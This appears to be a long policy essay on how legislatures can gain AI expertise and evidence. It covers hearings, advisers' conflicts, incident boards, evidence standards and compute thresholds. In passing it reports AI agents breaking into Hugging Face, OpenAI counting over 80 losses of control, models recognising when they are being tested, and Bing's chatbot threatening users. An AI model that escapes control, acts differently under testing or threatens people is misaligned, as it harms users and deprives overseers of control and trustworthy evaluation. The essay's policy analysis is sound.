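Members of 48 US state legislatures introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, or about 28 per state, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congressional staff come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, saying that their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no other direction.

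Outside groups provide some of the missing knowledge. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place technologists in congressional offices, while Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff who are already there. The fellowships usually last a year or two, so an office may lose its only technical specialist in the middle of an inquiry. Critics also complain that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks they do more good than harm but has asked why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

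### Dependence on industry for expertise

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for its developers, which offer salaries and shares that no legislature can match. If a congressional office has nobody who can explain a subject, a company will usually offer a briefing. The briefing may be accurate but leave out whatever would hurt the company. Hammond cited Nvidia, which has plenty of experts on chips and a large financial interest in the rules for selling them.

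Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer. Meta and Google spent $42.5 million of that, but they also lobby on many other subjects, so the amount spent on AI lobbying is unknown.

Legislators also use the companies' products for research. *The Economist* ran longer contributions to several parliaments through an AI detector, which flagged as much as 20% of what Canadian MPs said in the House of Commons in late 2025, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, but several MPs confirmed that they use AI for research. AI makes it easy to find a document or a rule of procedure, but it is a poor way to check whether a developer has told the truth, because the model has little information about unpublished records and may come from the company under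 examination.

### Short questioning rounds

Committees divide their time among members so that every party gets a turn. On 1 December 2025, the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture. Each witness had about five minutes for an opening statement, and each member then had six minutes for both questions and answers. The chair stopped Alfour as he was about to give an example of what Canada could do within its own borders. A member later asked him how Canada could stop development without falling behind other countries, and the chair gave him 20 seconds to reply. Alfour said the question raised three concerns but ran out of time while addressing the first, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2025).

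A short round also discourages follow-up questions. Linda Lapointe asked Alfour exactly what he would measure in an AI system. He mentioned persuasion, hacking and how few people a company needs to develop its next model, but named no test and gave no figures. Lapointe then moved on to international cooperation. With another ten minutes, she could have asked which test had convinced him and who had run it.

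Votes in the chamber shorten hearings further. They delayed the same committee's AI witnesses in February, according to its *Evidence* (2026), and the industry committee's on 1 June. At the June hearing, the lawyer Barry Sookman spent most of his five minutes arguing that new rules would slow the use of AI in Canada. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) records that the vice-chair interrupted him because of the delay, just after he had turned to frontier systems that might cause a catastrophe, where he thought caution was justified.

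Committees can fix much of this without spending anything. They can invite one technical witness instead of three, take the opening statement in writing and let a single member ask questions for half an hour. US House rules already let a committee have its staff question a witness for up to an hour, divided equally between the parties. Members lose some time on camera, which is probably why committees don't do it more often.

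### Turnover

Members and ministers change jobs faster than committees finish their work. The House of Commons science committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022 and published its final report in May 2024, just before a general election. By then, Parliament had no time left to give regulators new powers, as Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* noted. The committee addressed its recommendations to whoever won. One, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, was that the next government should name any developer that had refused to let AISI test a model before release, and publish the developer's reasons. Twenty months later, the new government was still declining to say which models AISI was testing.

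Governments can also abolish departments. In July 2026 Andy Burnham announced the end of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and split its work among three other departments, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

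The science committee lost the department it was meant to oversee. The Commons planned to change its rules on 14 September, leaving the committee with only the Government Office for Science, a small advisory body, and giving the rest of its remit to the business committee, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The AI minister was to answer Chi Onwurah's questions about the Hugging Face break-in by 18 September, four days after the change was due to weaken her committee's formal claim to those answers.

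A committee can protect its work by leaving its successor a file of the questions it asked, the answers it got and the promises that ministers and companies have not yet kept. Permanent staff are the best people to maintain the file, since they stay when members lose their seats.

### Overlapping committees

AI affects almost every subject a legislature covers, so many committees have a reasonable claim to study it. Canada's House of Commons is an extreme example.

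| Committee | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | AI and the labour force | Motion in June 2023, report in May 2024 |
| Ethics | The challenges of AI and how to regulate it | Motion on 17 September 2025, hearings that winter |
| Industry and technology | Opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in strategic industries | Motion on 22 September 2025, still hearing witnesses in June 2026 |
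| Science and research | AI | Under way in February 2026 |
| Heritage | AI and the cultural sector | Report in April 2026 |
| Status of women | Effects of AI, including deepfakes and medical bias | Four weeks of hearings, reported in November 2026 |

The ethics and industry committees agreed to study AI regulation within five days of each other. In its motion, the ethics committee asked for at least four meetings and for the AI minister to attend the first (openparliament.ca). Meanwhile, the science committee was approving a new budget for its own study (House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research, *Evidence*, 2026). Senate committees were also working on AI.

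Overlapping committee inquiries waste witnesses' time and can produce advice that a government cannot follow. In March, Michael Geist told the industry committee that copyright reform for AI was premature and that Canada should consider an exception for text and data mining (Geist, 2026, *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*). In April, the heritage committee, which had heard mostly from worried artists and cultural organisations, recommended that developers obtain creators' consent before training on their work (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*). A minister could cite evidence from one committee or the other to support whichever policy the government already preferred.

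Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that, by December, MPs from several parties were interested in a proposal for a standing committee on AI, a permanent committee with its own members. It would make most sense for frontier AI, where every committee needs the same technical evidence about the same few companies, which the new committee could collect once and share.

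The standing committee would be less suitable for everything else. Witnesses told the status of women committee that AI models trained on old medical records may mistake a woman's heart disease for anxiety, according to Head Topics' *MPs Told AI Worsens Domestic Abuse, Deepfakes and Medical Gender Bias*. Members who know about women's health are more likely than AI specialists to spot this. If the standing committee took over every study with "AI" in its title, it would have too much work, and the studies would lose that knowledge. A single committee is also easier for companies to lobby.

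Canadian legislators already have a cross-party caucus on emerging technology, open to members of both chambers. They can use its meetings to learn about the risks and how other countries handle them, according to The Logic. The caucus costs almost nothing, but its informal meetings do not give members the power to summon anyone.

### Secrecy

Some evidence about frontier AI is secret because it would help a competitor or an attacker. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic declined to give the British business committee the full version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It said that publishing the redacted parts could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's stated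 objection was to publication, so it would need another reason to refuse this request.

Government secrets are harder to obtain. Members of the US Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one. A member may therefore hear about a model's ability to help make a biological weapon without the office's only technical expert present. In Britain, a committee of parliamentarians nominated by the Prime Minister oversees the intelligence services. Ordinary select committees have no right to see the same material.

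The British government is planning another special committee, to examine spending on nuclear weapons and submarines. According to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, the Prime Minister would appoint its members from the House of Commons, and they would consider reports that auditors cannot publish. Parliament could do something similar for AISI's tests of hacking and biological abilities. The drawback is that the Prime Minister would choose who examines the government. Members could also be unable to explain to colleagues why they support a bill. A better arrangement would let the Commons elect the members and require them to publish at least their conclusion on each test.

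### Party incentives

Legislators have to win elections, and careful technical findings rarely help them do that. At the Canadian industry committee's June hearing, the Conservative Ted Falk had the first round of questions after Sookman's interrupted remarks about frontier AI. He asked Sookman to name the "most egregious" parts of the Liberal government's old AI bill. The Liberal Parm Bains went next, mentioning an advanced space company in his home town and asking how AI was changing the space business. Sookman's criticism of the bill was informative and Bains's interest in local jobs was legitimate, but nobody had yet asked about the catastrophic risks Sookman had mentioned.

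Joint requests make it harder for one side to use the evidence against the other. In Australia, the Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed their committee's October letter on AI to the Prime Minister, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Having both signatures prevented the government from dismissing the letter as an opposition campaign and made it difficult for the opposition to disown it later. The chair and the senior opposition member of a committee can also agree on a list of questions before a hearing and divide it between them.

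### Dependence on the government for test results

No legislature runs its own laboratory for frontier models, so members see official test results when a minister decides to share them. When Burnham read out parts of AISI's letter to the Liaison Committee, he also had sources that the MPs did not. LBC reported that on the Saturday before the hearing he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office brings it closer to the Prime Minister, which may help its warnings reach him, but does not improve Parliament's access to them.

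New laws may not solve this problem. The Australian committee wants independent experts to audit developers and report risks and incidents to the government. It also wants the country's signals intelligence agency to get early access to any frontier model trained there. Both measures could improve safety, but the information would go to ministers and officials. A legislature that passes such a law should add a clause requiring that a named committee receive the results on the same day as the government, in confidence if necessary.

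### Offices that assess technology

Several legislatures have set up offices to explain science to their members. The best known is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972. Committee leaders asked for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Its staff included more than 100 scientists, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

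The OTA cost $22 million a year at the end, or about $45 million in today's money. The four AI companies spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, who argued in 2018 for reviving the office, thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million, according to Transformer.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work. Its science team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Kosar called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

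| Office | Who does the work | What it produces | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO science team, United States | Its own staff, including 42 with doctorates in early 2025 | Advice in as little as 24 hours, two-page briefs in three months, longer assessments | Two assessments of generative AI in 2024, and one in 2025 |
| POST, United Kingdom | A small staff and doctoral students on short fellowships | Mostly four-page briefings for both Houses | A briefing on AI policy in January 2024 |
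| STOA, European Parliament | Outside researchers, on topics that a panel of members chooses | Commissioned studies and workshops | A centre for AI since 2019 |
| OPECST, France | 18 deputies and 18 senators, with staff support | Reports that the members write after their own hearings | A report on generative AI in November 2024 |
| TAB, Germany | A research institute under contract to parliament | Long studies and shorter background papers | A study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch |

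The German office was quick because it already existed when ChatGPT appeared. A parliament that starts hiring after a breakthrough will spend those six months recruiting staff. The French arrangement is slower and takes up members' time, but the members who write a report understand it well enough to defend it in a debate.

None of these offices regularly tests frontier models. GAO comes closest, with a 15-person laboratory that builds data tools and gives hands-on help with its AI reports. In GAO's April 2026 list of finished and ongoing technology assessments since 2019, eight titles mention AI, on subjects such as drug development and weather forecasting, but none mentions frontier capabilities (Williams Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Committees send GAO most of its work, so they could ask it for a study of frontier capabilities.

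Budgets may also limit a legislature's own fact-finding. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) requested $933 million for 2026, partly for science and technology, according to MeriTalk. Congress gave it about $812 million, the same as the year before. Even if GAO gets its full request for 2027, it will have a tenth fewer staff than in late 2024. Voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, as Kosar pointed out, so few members want to campaign for more.

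### Can expertise narrow a legislature's judgement?

Some critics think legislators already listen too much to technical experts. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, argued that AI policy led by technologists will miss effects on work, law, medicine and other areas that technologists know little about. His main example is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers, and whose 12 members had to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described the proposed service in detail but included only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt thought this was mainly a problem for economists, who might have asked whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out.

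He said market research suggested that it usually did not. This part of his example is weak for frontier AI, because a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. His wider argument still holds, because technical knowledge does not settle how much risk the public should accept.

Mittelsteadt wrote that government had too few technical staff and that ignorance would lead to bad policy. He objected to putting technical staff in charge and leaving other experts out. A committee with no technical staff may defer more to outside experts, because nobody in the room can help members challenge a wrong answer from the head of an AI company.

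How an office presents its work also matters. GAO's technology assessments set out policy options and the considerations for each, which leaves the choice to members. A technical unit for AI could do the same and include an economist and a lawyer. Byrne has also explored a panel of 10,000 citizens that all select committees could consult, according to Head Topics' *UK Select Committees Form New Liaison Sub-Committee to Examine Their Own Operations*. Such a panel could tell members what risks people are willing to take, though it would not help with checking test scores.

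### Advisers with interests of their own

People who know enough to advise a legislature often have ties to the companies it is studying. Matt Clifford gave evidence to the Commons science committee in November 2023 as the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, according to the committee's transcript. By 2026 he was chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 31 July, officials learned that he also intended to work for Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could do both if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not pass on what he learned at ARIA.

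Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later, Onwurah asked the government what assessment it had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having somebody leave the room. Clifford announced his resignation on 6 September but stayed until November under stricter conditions, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic (McDonald (2026)). Nobody has shown that he misused his position. But leaving the room works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions, and this one could have affected a large share of ARIA's.

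Such moves are common. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, on condition that he does not lobby the government for Anthropic, and that the sitting MP Tom Tugendhat has a paid role with the AI company Brox.ai. Liam Booth-Smith, Anthropic's witness at the business committee's October hearing, is a member of the House of Lords.

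Conflicts of interest also exist on the other side of the debate. Leahy told the Canadian ethics committee that he advised ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Alfour said he had helped to found it. They were right to disclose this, and members could take it into account. A committee's own adviser works in private and may draft its questions, so the committee needs stricter rules for advisers than for witnesses.

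Before appointing an adviser, the committee should ask about shares (including any not yet received), research grants, free access to models, campaign work and talks about future jobs, and publish the answers. Somebody who holds shares in a developer should not advise on a rule for developers, however honest they are. The committee could also ask its advisers to wait a year before working for a company it has examined. This will put off some good candidates, so the committee may have to pay more or choose academics who have studied the models without working for the companies.

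### What would help, and what it would cost

The main remedies deal with different limits, and a legislature can combine them.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent technical staff | Lack of expertise, turnover, reliance on company briefings | From a few salaries to about $100 million a year for a new OTA | Secrecy, and government control of test results |
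| Standing AI committee | Overlap and loss of knowledge between inquiries | Members' time and a small staff | Short hearings and party incentives |
| Paid specialist advisers | Missing expertise in one inquiry | Fees for the days they work | Knowledge leaves with them, and they may have conflicts |
| Commissioned tests | Dependence on the government for results | Computing, testers' time and negotiation over access | Unreleased models, unless the developer agrees |
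| Independent incident board | Lack of time and skill for investigations, party incentives, some secrecy | Up to that of an aviation board, roughly $140 million a year in the United States | Gradual harms, and dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

A legislature with little money should start by hiring two or three permanent technical staff. They can choose advisers, brief whichever committee is studying AI, and tell members when a company has avoided a question. They would also make commissioned tests better value, because they could specify the tests and notice wrong results. AISI is exempt from normal civil service pay limits, and a parliament could exempt its own specialists too. Their pay still wouldn't match what the companies offer, but it might attract people who want to work in public service.

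Commissioned tests can be fairly cheap if the question is narrow. A committee could pay a university to check whether a safeguard that a company described at a hearing works in the version the public can use. The committee could not afford to copy AISI, whose budget is about $80 million a year. It would also need the developer's permission to test an internal model.

An independent incident board would be the most ambitious of these changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, has five members, no more than three from one party, and about 400 staff. It can demand records and examine wreckage. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and a full report in one to two years. Courts hearing claims for damages cannot use its reports as evidence, which makes people more willing to talk about causes. The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations,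 so regulators and legislators still decide what to do.

A board for AI similar to those that investigate air crashes could have begun work on the Hugging Face break-in within days, instead of leaving OpenAI to choose three outside researchers and agree on the scope with them. It would have needed two powers that air crash investigators seldom need: the power to make developers report incidents, which can otherwise stay hidden, and a legal right to copy logs and preserve the model before the company changed either. OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control, so the board would have to study a few in depth and only record the rest.

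The board should be separate from any new AI regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single regulator that would set codes of practice, monitor harms and impose penalties, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. If that regulator also investigated incidents, it would sometimes have to decide whether its own code was at fault. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 to avoid this kind of conflict.

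The board would still depend partly on industry. The NTSB asks manufacturers and airlines to lend it experts, since they know the aircraft best, but bars their lawyers from taking part and writes the conclusions itself. An AI board would probably have to use developers' engineers in the same way. It could also hire people from rival companies, provided they had sold their shares. It could let the legislature's technical staff read evidence that it could not publish.

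## Deciding how much evidence a rule needs

Technical staff and an incident board would improve the evidence a committee gets, but members would still have to vote before the evidence was complete. How much evidence they need depends mostly on how much harm the rule would do if it proved unnecessary. A duty to report incidents would do little harm, so it needs little evidence, whereas a ban on a type of research needs a great deal. AI researchers have argued about how much evidence to require since 2024, though they agree more than the tone of the argument suggests.

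### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote California's frontier AI report, and 16 other researchers called for AI policy to rest on scientific understanding. They wrote that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting rules that commit them heavily. In July 2025 the group and three new members published a fuller version. They wanted legislators to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about safety, and protecting outside researchers from bans and lawsuits.

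Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticised the 2024 version. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that requiring a very high standard of evidence makes legislators neglect risks that are hard to study. For example, researchers can easily spot a language model that insults a group of people and train it to stop, but the same model may keep making subtler associations that few tests catch. Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong.

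A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Both groups want governments to act now to get outside testing, more disclosure and better records of harm. Bommasani's group would hold back stronger rules until the evidence on marginal risk is good, but Casper and colleagues worry that this standard is so vague that opponents of regulation can always say it hasn't been met. They also complained that five of the 17 authors on the Bommasani paper had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The paper's 2025 version lists several such ties, which answers much of that complaint, though the ties themselves remain.

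### How far the tobacco comparison goes

In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted doubtful science and then said the evidence was too uncertain to act on. Casper and colleagues see a risk that the same will happen with AI. They print three quotations with the topic removed and invite readers to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

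The similarity between the quotations doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to a very large number of deaths, and the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The comparison is therefore stronger for break-ins by AI agents, which have left logs, than for human extinction.

Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right. A fair test of the analogy would also include warnings that proved exaggerated. In 2019, for example, OpenAI called a GPT model too dangerous to release, then released the full version nine months later without any disaster.

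Companies do not always ask for delay. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the California bill but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. OpenAI changed its position only after it had evidence from its own models.

The history suggests three questions for a witness who wants more evidence before a committee acts: what finding would be enough, who is collecting the evidence, and when will it arrive? If the witness can't answer, members have no reason to expect that waiting will help.

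### A break-even calculation

Suppose a rule would cost 2 units, where a unit might be a billion pounds. Without the rule there is some chance, p, of a loss of 100 units, and the rule would prevent 60% of that loss. The expected benefit is p × 0.6 × 100, or 60p. The rule pays for itself if 60p is more than 2, so the break-even chance is:

2 / 60 = 0.033, or about 3.3%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the method makes the decision easier, because members need to judge only whether the chance of the loss is above 3.3%, not exactly what it is. A 1% chance is below that break-even point, while 10% and 20% are above it. The difference would therefore matter for this rule, although OpenAI's witness in New York said it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%.

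| What changes | Calculation | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 / (0.6 × 100) | 3.3% |
| The rule prevents only 10% of the loss | 2 / (0.1 × 100) | 20% |
| The loss is permanent, and ten times as large as a result | 2 / (0.6 × 1,000) | 0.33% |
| The danger lasts one year, but repeal takes five | 10 / (0.6 × 100) | 16.7% |

A permanent loss counts for more because it includes everything people would otherwise have had afterwards. The legislature also can't wait for the first accident before regulating. But anyone can push the break-even chance (the probability of harm above which a rule is worth having) towards zero by naming a larger loss, so a committee should ask for evidence that the rule would work, in addition to evidence of the danger. Rules can also do permanent harm, for instance by delaying a medicine that would have saved lives.

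In the last row, the rule costs 2 units a year. It would cost 2 units in total if the legislature repealed it on time, and 10 if repeal took five years, for the same protection. Members who doubt that they could repeal a rule should therefore want better evidence before passing it.

Waiting can be worth more than acting if it reveals whether the danger is real. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that the loss is certain if it is. Passing the rule now is worth 0.05 × 60 − 2, or 1 unit. Suppose also that a study could settle the question before the loss occurs. The legislature would then pass the rule only if the danger were real, so waiting would be worth 0.05 × (60 − 2), or 2.9 units.

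However, the danger might arrive before the study is finished. With these figures, waiting is still the better choice unless a real danger has more than about a 66% chance of arriving first. If the danger is 20% likely to be real, that threshold falls to about 14%. Waiting has no value if nobody is doing the study.

Much of the research dispute is about these last two points. People who expect good evidence soon, and no disaster before then, should want to wait before passing a costly rule, while those who think companies will keep the evidence to themselves should want a law that makes them disclose it.

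### A ladder of rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, for example, an ingredient ban is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to pass process rules because these produce the missing information.

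| Rule | What a committee should be able to show | What a mistake would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers know something important that officials don't | Staff time, and reports that nobody reads |
| Access for evaluators | Outsiders have found things a company missed, or a company has turned them away | Engineers' time, and a risk of leaks |
| Testing before release | A test separates dangerous models from safe ones reasonably well, and enough people can run it | Late products, and false confidence in models that pass |
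| Power to halt | A danger could grow faster than a court or legislature can act | Interrupted services, and misuse of the power |
| Prohibition | The harm is grave, lighter rules would not prevent it, and the law can define the banned activity | Lost benefits, and work that moves abroad |

Most of a reporting duty's value comes from the decisions it improves, which the simple formula leaves out. If the duty cost 0.1 units and directly prevented 1% of the loss, its break-even chance under the formula would be 10%, higher than for the much more expensive rule above. But in the example with a 5% chance of danger, a conclusive study raised the expected gain from 1 unit to 2.9, so the evidence was worth 1.9 units. A reporting duty that supplied the same evidence for 0.1 units would be worth far more than it cost.

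The events of 2026 already justify a reporting duty. OpenAI had published only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from the company. The evidence for compulsory access is nearly as strong. The METR researchers who read the Hugging Face transcripts found a different motive from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had decided what the researchers could see.

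Compulsory testing involves two rules, one requiring a company to have its model tested and report the results, and another barring it from releasing a model that fails. The British government says AISI's tests have led to changes before release, which supports the first rule. The second requires more confidence in the tests, because some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law to include both rules and to require risk assessments before training and internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). His support makes the rules easier to pass but is little evidence of how well the tests work.

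A power to halt dangerous AI models needs two standards of evidence, one for creating the power and a higher one for using it. California's administration proposed such a power in November 2026. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), their order would take effect at once, a developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. They would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed and then investigate what happened. These restrictions limit the harm from a mistaken order, so legislators can reasonably create the power on weaker evidence than they would want for a ban. Britain also lacks such a power, which is one of the ten gaps its business committee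 listed.

The same proposal includes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input. There is still little evidence to justify using that power. AISI noted in November that Anthropic had not yet seen fully autonomous development of new models. A legislature could still decide now who would set a cap and what evidence they would need, since agreeing on those questions takes months.

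### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence without assuming which AI risks are serious. In February 2025 they graded six countries and the European Union against these goals. The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada each fully met one goal, by having an AI safety institute. The EU did much better, although most of its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The last column of the table reflects SB 53 and related California laws.

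| Goal | EU, as graded in February 2025 | California, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A government AI institute | Yes | Partly: relies on the federal CAISI |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | Yes | No |
| 3. Basic information about each model | Yes | Partly: intended uses, but not scale |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | Partly | No: recommended in November |
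| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Reports on use and effects after release | Yes | No |
| 8. Description of security measures | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Reports on computing resources | Partly | No |
| 10. Documented shutdown procedures | Partly | No: recommended in November |
| 11. Documents open to the public and officials | Partly | Partly: the public sees edited versions |
| 12. Courts can compare developers' documents | No | No |
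| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | Partly: a separate law covers images, video and audio |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for some employees |
| 15. Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, with a narrow definition |

California now meets five of the goals, though some with gaps, and partly meets another four. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Britain still relies on voluntary testing.

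Casper and colleagues' twelfth goal would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. They quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may use the document. If every developer had to keep the same records, a company could no longer protect itself by writing less than its competitors. A legislature would still have to decide how to reconcile this goal with an incident board whose reports courts cannot use, since staff may speak less freely if their words could be used in a lawsuit.

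Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of making too many companies register "practically negligible", which is fair for one form. Fifteen duties in several jurisdictions would strain a small developer, even if they barely affected a company the size of Google. A committee can start with the duties whose paperwork it has the staff to read, since unread paperwork provides no evidence.

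### From the California report to SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that included all of these except compulsory outside assessment.

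*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study by a team under Scott Singer, says the law "aims to alleviate this dilemma by generating more evidence". Companies design and describe their own safeguards, and officials check those descriptions. The study is not independent of the policy it examines. Singer also worked on the California report, and one of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic. The study does acknowledge that California needs more information on serious incidents and better ways to assess models.

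SB 53 was meant to generate evidence, but it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which was the most important evidence to emerge in the law's first year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Newsom's wish for better evidence was a respectable reason to hold back the stronger parts of SB 1047 in 2024, but a poor reason to define incidents so narrowly in 2025. Legislators already knew that companies held information the state lacked, and requiring companies to report near misses would have imposed little burden.

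In November 2026 the state published its next recommendations, which include state-set standards, independent testing throughout development, broader incident reporting and the emergency powers described above (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Legislature still has to approve the new powers. Newsom had already signed one law setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a register of AI auditors. Alondra Nelson, one of the 17 researchers who had asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024, was among the experts who advised on the recommendations.

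Two years after vetoing SB 1047 for lack of evidence, California's governor was asking for a power to shut down models. The break-in had changed the evidence on containment, although it had not caused the mass casualties that the bill's opponents said nobody had shown. Recommendations came four months after the break-in, and California has not yet amended its law.

### When the yardstick stops working

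SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic was measuring roughly what the state laws measure.

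By that measure, most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" in California or New York. Anthropic would not have had to publish SB 53's transparency report before releasing them, and probably wouldn't have to report an incident that involved only one of them. The company very likely remains subject to the laws, because a commenter on the same post inferred that its largest models used more computing power. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any Claude model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

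Casper and colleagues defended compute thresholds for process rules, arguing that a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork. They had in mind a threshold that covers too many models, but Anthropic's figures show it covering too few, which is worse for a law meant to produce evidence. A legislature could lower the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ within two years to cover equally capable models.

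OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring the model instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to each next piece of text, called a token. Averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next produces a figure called the loss:

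loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability of the correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same result on another scale. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the uncertainty at each token is roughly that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

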